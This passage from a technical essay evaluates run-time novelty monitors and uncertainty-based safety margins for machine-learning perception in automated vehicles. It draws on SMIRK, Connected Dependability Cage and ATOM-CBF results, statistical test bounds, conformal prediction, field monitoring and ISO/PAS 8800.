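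The reason is in the hazard analysis, where Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but easy to control, because the driver can still brake. Needless emergency braking can also kill, and the driver cannot counteract it. Letting the alarm suppress braking is therefore defensible in a system that only assists a driver. In a driverless car nobody else would brake, so the same alarm would be a reason for caution.

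Borg and colleagues tested SMIRK on two sets of simulated images, one used by the developers and one kept for independent verification. The table gives the results for objects within 80 metres.

| Images | Monitor | False detections | Missed pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test (105,588) | Off | 444 | 173 |
| | On | 13 | 193 |
| Verification (158,066) | Off | 330 | 210 |
| | On | 23 | 2,972 |

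On the internal test images, the monitor removed nearly all false detections but caused 20 extra misses. On the verification images, it removed 307 false detections and 2,762 correct ones, and every pedestrian it rejected was within 50 metres.

The likely explanation is that the people in the verification images looked different from those in the training images. The training images showed a casually dressed man, a businessman and a woman in business-casual clothes, and the internal test images showed two people in similar clothes. The verification images showed a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. Of the 2,762 detections the monitor rejected, 2,546 were correct detections of the construction worker.

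SMIRK still met its requirements. With the monitor on, it missed 3.2% of pedestrians within 50 metres, below the 7% limit. But that figure averages over the three people. Borg and colleagues ran the same scenarios with each of them, so about a third of the close images should show the construction worker, which puts his miss rate at around 9%. A single wrong rejection can also have lasting effects, because once SMIRK rejects an object, it treats that object as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter.

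Two other design choices limit what the monitor can do. Borg and colleagues first applied the autoencoder to the whole image. This worked for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a single strange object made too little difference to the total error. They therefore applied it only to the contents of detected boxes, so it never examines a pedestrian the network missed. They also switched it off within 10 metres, where it could not reliably tell cylinders from people.

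In simulated driving, SMIRK braked at the first possible frame in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, four of which featured the construction worker. It still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, a person 20 metres ahead ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres a second, and the car had barely slowed when it hit them, even though perception had caused no delay.

### Comparing two perception paths

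One monitor in the *Connected Dependability Cage* compares the objects reported by several perception networks that use different sensors, and does not depend on novelty. To limit false alarms, it considers only objects in a zone around the car. The zone's size depends on speed, steering angle and braking distance. The monitor raises an alarm if the networks disagree about an object's class, position or size by more than the hazard analysis allows.

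The test vehicle was a Volkswagen ID.3 with one network for camera images and one for lidar data. In a parking lot, the researchers put a box with a poster of a car in the vehicle's path. The camera network classified the poster as a truck, and the lidar network assigned it no class. When the box entered the zone, the monitor triggered an emergency stop.

Comparing the two paths can catch a pedestrian that one of them misses, but it works less well if they tend to miss the same people. If each path misses one pedestrian in 100 and the misses are independent, both miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters. If the lidar path misses a tenth of the people the camera path misses, perhaps because both have trouble in fog, the figure is once in 1,000. The full design settles disagreements by a vote among several networks, but the test vehicle had only two, which can't form a majority when they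 disagree, so stopping was the natural response.

The second monitor checks camera images for anomalies. The researchers had a person lie on the ground in front of the car, a posture absent from the training data. The monitor raised an alarm, the car stopped, and the system saved the recording. After retraining on that recording, the network recognised the person as a pedestrian and the monitor raised no alarm. This is a useful demonstration of the process, but the second run repeated a scene from the new training data, so it is weak evidence of how the system would handle other people lying on other roads.

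In the full design, an anomaly alarm switches the car to a simpler perception path without machine learning. This path clusters neighboring lidar points and fits basic shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. The idea is sound because a solid obstacle reflects the laser whether or not it resembles anything in a training set. However, a person lying down is not shaped like an upright cylinder, so the fallback could at best report an unidentified object. It would then have to treat that object as something to avoid, which Uber's system failed to do in Tempe.

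The evaluation does not show how well the two monitors or the switch to the fallback path work. The researchers tested the monitors separately, gave no detection or false-alarm rates, and did not test the switch. They plan to do so on public roads.

### A safety margin that grows with uncertainty

*ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) makes the car more cautious as its perception network becomes more uncertain, whereas an alarm forces a yes-or-no decision. It builds on control barrier functions, a standard tool for keeping a machine within safe limits. Engineers define a function *h* of the machine's state that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. A filter then changes the planned steering and speed only as much as needed to keep *h* from falling below zero.

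In their experiments *h* was

*h* = |*α*| − arcsin(*r*/*d*),

where *d* is the distance to an obstacle, *r* is its radius and *α* is the angle between the vehicle's heading and the direction of the obstacle. It is positive when the vehicle points past the obstacle. With an obstacle of radius 1 metre at 10 metres, the vehicle must point at least 5.7 degrees to one side. If the network wrongly estimates the distance as 20 metres, the filter allows any heading more than 2.9 degrees off, and the vehicle may hit the obstacle.

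An earlier version of this method guarantees safety if engineers know the largest error that the network can make. They don't know it for unfamiliar inputs. Yun and Azizan replace the fixed limit with one that adapts to each measurement *y*,

*ε*(*y*) = ‖*φ* · Unc(*y*)‖,

where Unc(*y*) is the uncertainty score and *φ* contains the largest ratios of actual error to score, one for distance and one for angle, in a set of familiar examples. If the score doubles, the assumed error doubles too, and the filter keeps the vehicle further away.

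The test used a simulated small racing car with lidar. The car's network was trained on small round obstacles and tested on much larger squares, triangles and stars, with 1,000 runs for each method.

| Filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Margin from a single-network score | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Margin from a deep ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

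In a second simulation, a four-legged robot with a camera trained on spheres in clear conditions and then faced a cube in artificial fog. It collided in 97 of 100 runs without the margin and in none with it.

The ensemble detected novelty better than the single-network score, with an AUROC of 0.997 against 0.956, but choosing it on that basis would have produced a less useful vehicle, because it left the car stuck in two-thirds of the runs. Its uncertainty rose so sharply on unfamiliar obstacles that the margin became excessive.

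Yun and Azizan describe the result as empirical and offer no guarantee. For the single-network score, the actual error in distance was within the assumed limit only 21% of the time, so the car stayed safe even though the error usually exceeded the limit. The network also only had to estimate the position of one obstacle, whose presence and radius were assumed, so it could not overlook the obstacle as a pedestrian detector can overlook a person. Yun and Azizan point out that other methods offer guarantees under unfamiliar inputs, but these need either correct labels while the machine is running or advance knowledge of how far conditions can shift. Neither is available for a scenario in area 3.

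### Whether a monitor lowers the residual risk

Each premise of the argument holds in only a fraction of encounters, and the fractions multiply. In the earlier example, 60% of unknown hazardous encounters involve unfamiliar inputs. If the monitor raises an alarm in 80% of those and the car responds in time to 70% of the alarms, the monitor prevents harm in 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 34%, of the unknown hazardous encounters. About two-thirds of the risk remains, although none of the three figures is bad on its own.

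False alarms add risk. Assume again one dangerous error per 1,000 hours, always in an unknown scenario, and suppose that one in 100 of these errors would lead to a collision. That makes 0.01 collisions per 1,000 hours, of which the monitor prevents 0.0034. With the optimistic filter described above, the car also makes 11 needless emergency stops in that time. If one in 1,000 of these stops ends in a rear-end collision, the monitor causes 0.011 collisions, about three times as many as it prevents.

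Now suppose that the car only slows down after an alarm. This prevents harm after 30% of the alarms, but only one needless slowdown in 100,000 leads to a collision. The monitor then prevents 0.0014 collisions and causes 0.0001. The weaker response is better here, although it helps in fewer than half as many encounters. The figures are invented, and the collisions may differ in severity, but a developer who wants to claim that a monitor reduces risk needs real values for all these quantities.

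### How many novel hazards a test needs

Suppose a monitor catches every one of *n* novel hazards in a test. If its true miss rate is *p* and the hazards are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the answer is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

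Claiming a miss rate below 1% therefore requires about 300 novel hazards without a miss. With 30 hazards and no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 10%. If the monitor misses one of *n* hazards, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, so claiming a rate below 1% requires about 470 hazards.

By this rule, Yun and Azizan's 1,000 runs without a collision put the collision rate below 0.3%, and the robot's 100 runs put it below 3%. Both limits apply only to obstacles produced in the same way by the same simulator.

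It is easier to collect many images than independent ones. The SMIRK verification set contains tens of thousands of images of the construction worker, but he is only one of the three unfamiliar people in it. Even if the monitor had accepted all three every time, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of unfamiliar people it rejects would have been 63%.

No one can draw a random sample of unknown hazards. Testers can invent hazards and keep them secret from the developers, but the sample then reflects the testers' imagination. Hazards that turn up on the road after the developers have finalized the monitor's design are probably a better source. These were unknown at the time, though a company may need years to collect 300 of them.

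The same rule applies to testing the whole vehicle. A car has to drive 30 million kilometres without behaving hazardously to show, at 95% confidence, that it does so less than once in 10 million kilometres. *Connected Dependability Cage* cites an estimate that validating a motorway function may take more than 6.62 billion kilometres. After the network changes, it is unclear how many of the kilometres driven with the old version still count as evidence.

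Some evidence of this kind is unavoidable, since ISO 21448 relies on statistical testing for unknown scenarios. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues' summary, the standard's methods include searching for such scenarios by varying relevant parameters, systematically or at random. This can find a dangerous combination of speed, distance and light, but not an electric scooter if no parameter represents one.

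### Why novelty breaks conformal guarantees

Conformal prediction seems to get around the shortage of data, because it gives a guarantee from a modest number of examples without assuming a particular distribution. Yun and Azizan took the idea for their margin from conformal prediction.

Suppose a network estimates the distance to a pedestrian and also outputs an uncertainty. The developers take 99 labelled examples that they kept out of training and compute for each one

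*s* = |estimated distance − true distance| / uncertainty.

The method sorts the 99 values and takes the 95th. If that value is 2.0 and the uncertainty for a new pedestrian is 1.5 metres, the method reports the estimated distance plus or minus 3 metres. This interval contains the true distance with at least 95% probability.

For any network, the proof requires only that the examples be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 99 old examples and the new one is equally probable. The new value of *s* is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95.

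A novel input breaks this assumption. If the 99 examples show people in ordinary clothes and the new one shows a person in reflective strips, the new example does not come from the same source as the others. Its error may well be the largest of the 100, and the calculation does not limit its size. Dividing by the uncertainty helps if the uncertainty rises enough on such inputs, but no proof shows that it does, and this is the second premise.

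Including some novel examples in the calibration set does not solve the problem either, because the guarantee holds only on average over all inputs. If 1% of pedestrians are unusual, the interval can be wrong for all of them and about 4% of the others and still be correct for 95% of pedestrians overall.

Developers can use the same procedure to set a monitor's threshold, but it then limits only the false-alarm rate on familiar images. Consecutive video frames are not exchangeable with calibration images from other drives, so this limit holds only as an average over many drives like those in the calibration set.

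### What field monitoring finds

An alarm that comes too late to help one car may still help others. The car can save the recording and send it to the manufacturer, where engineers reproduce the situation and establish whether it causes hazardous behaviour. If it does, the scenario is now known, and they can retrain the network or restrict the function across the whole fleet. A delay of weeks is acceptable for this purpose, and so is a much higher false-alarm rate than a driver would tolerate.

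False alarms still take up storage and reviewers' time. The sensors in the project behind *Connected Dependability Cage* produce 33.3 gigabytes per kilometre, or about 1.3 terabytes in an hour at 40 km/h. If the car saved 10 seconds for each of 90 alarm bursts an hour, it would keep a quarter of everything it recorded, and someone would have to search that for the few interesting scenes.

ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to define a field monitoring process before release. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, an on-board mechanism can capture situations that triggered an emergency reaction, those in which the driver unexpectedly took over, and those in which the car brought itself to a safe stop. Legislators rely on such monitoring too. Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that the European Union's type approval for automated driving leaves the uncertainties unresolved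 at sale and adjusts both the rules and the technology afterwards. Eriksson thinks this makes the public subjects of an experiment. The criticism has some force, since a hazard found through field monitoring has already occurred on a road.

A monitor records only what it flags, so it misses hazards that look familiar, such as the people crouching beside parked cars. An unexpected takeover is a valuable additional trigger for recording because it depends on what the driver saw. A driver who brakes for a crouching child reveals the error even if every novelty score was low. This trigger is not available in cars without a driver.

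Manufacturers can also save frames at random. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, records 3.6 billion frames a day. If the cars save one frame in 10,000, the manufacturer receives 360,000 a day. At the error rate assumed earlier, it would have to check five days' worth, or 1.8 million frames, to find one dangerous error on average. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to find rare hazards, but it doesn't share the monitor's blind spots, so it can show whether the monitor misses frequent errors.

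### Estimating how much is still unknown

Records from the field also allow an estimate of how often something new will turn up. Suppose a manufacturer has recorded 2,000 events in which a car behaved hazardously and has sorted them by the condition that triggered each one. Some conditions, such as low sun, occur hundreds of times. Thirty have occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the probability that the next event has a new type of condition at

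30 / 2,000 = 1.5%.

The reason is that if an event picked at random from the 2,000 had come last, its condition would have been new only if none of the other 1,999 events shared it. This is true of 30 events.

The estimate is attractive for area 3 because it doesn't require a list of the unknown conditions. If the fleet records one hazardous event every 5,000 kilometres, it should meet a new type of condition about once every 333,000 kilometres. But the 1.5% could consist of one fairly common unseen condition or a thousand extremely rare ones. The estimate also doesn't account for severity, so it cannot measure residual risk by itself.

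It assumes that the events are independent and come from a distribution that stays the same. Two hundred cars that brake for the same badly placed sign count as 200 events but are evidence of only one condition. If the manufacturer starts selling in a country with kangaroos, the old records no longer represent the conditions its cars will meet. The arrival of electric scooters would have had the same effect.

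The result also depends on how finely analysts divide the conditions. "Low sun" may have 300 events as a single type, but if analysts split it by season, road surface and direction of travel, many of the resulting types will have only one event, and the estimate will rise although nothing on the road has changed. Analysts should therefore set the categories before they count.

Selection is the most serious problem for a monitor. If the 2,000 events consist only of those that triggered an alarm, the 1.5% is the chance that the next flagged event is new. Hazards that the monitor cannot detect never enter the records, however many are collected. A low estimate may mean either that few new hazards remain or that the monitor keeps detecting the same ones.

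### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, applies these ideas to machine learning. It is a publicly available specification, which is less formal than a full standard, and ISO (2024) already lists its first edition as due for revision. A clause on measures during operation covers technical safety measures in the vehicle, collecting field data, and retraining and re-approving a network. It also calls for developers to re-evaluate the safety argument continually after release.

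Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example for the British standards body BSI. As Hawkins restates the specification, developers have to identify safety requirements that support the measures taken during operation. They also have to report any part of the input space where the network does not meet its requirements, so that the rest of the vehicle can compensate. During the design phase, they also aim to find architectural measures, which could include monitors, against insufficiencies discovered only after release.

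In the example of a stop sign detector, a step before the network rejects images that are too dark, too noisy or from a damaged camera. A rejection could put the vehicle into a safe state. This is the simplest kind of run-time monitor, and it handles conditions that developers can list in advance.

Hawkins also shows how requirements for single frames depend on the rest of the system. One requirement is that the network must detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames. Another allows it to report a nonexistent sign in up to 1% of frames. At 10 frames a second, 1% could mean 360 false signs an hour, so the figure is acceptable only if later software waits for several consistent frames or checks a map. Similarly, a monitor requirement of "at most 1% false alarms" has no clear meaning for safety until developers state how alarms cluster in time and what the car does after each one.

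For the safety argument, Hodge and colleagues recommend an update strategy that specifies how to respond immediately to an alert, assess its impact and correct the cause. They also recommend that the system log any violation that would invalidate the safety case. An alarm can then count as evidence against the developers' assumptions. If the safety case assumes that 1% of frames are unlike the training data and the fleet's monitors flag 4%, the assumption is wrong, even if no one has been harmed. A rate of 1% supports the assumption only to the extent that tests have shown the monitor can recognise such frames.

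More specific guidance on monitors is beginning to appear. DIN's *Goals, Methods and Metrics for Automated/Semi-Automated Runtime Monitoring of AI Systems* (2025) is a German specification, published in English, on detecting performance losses not caused by an attack.
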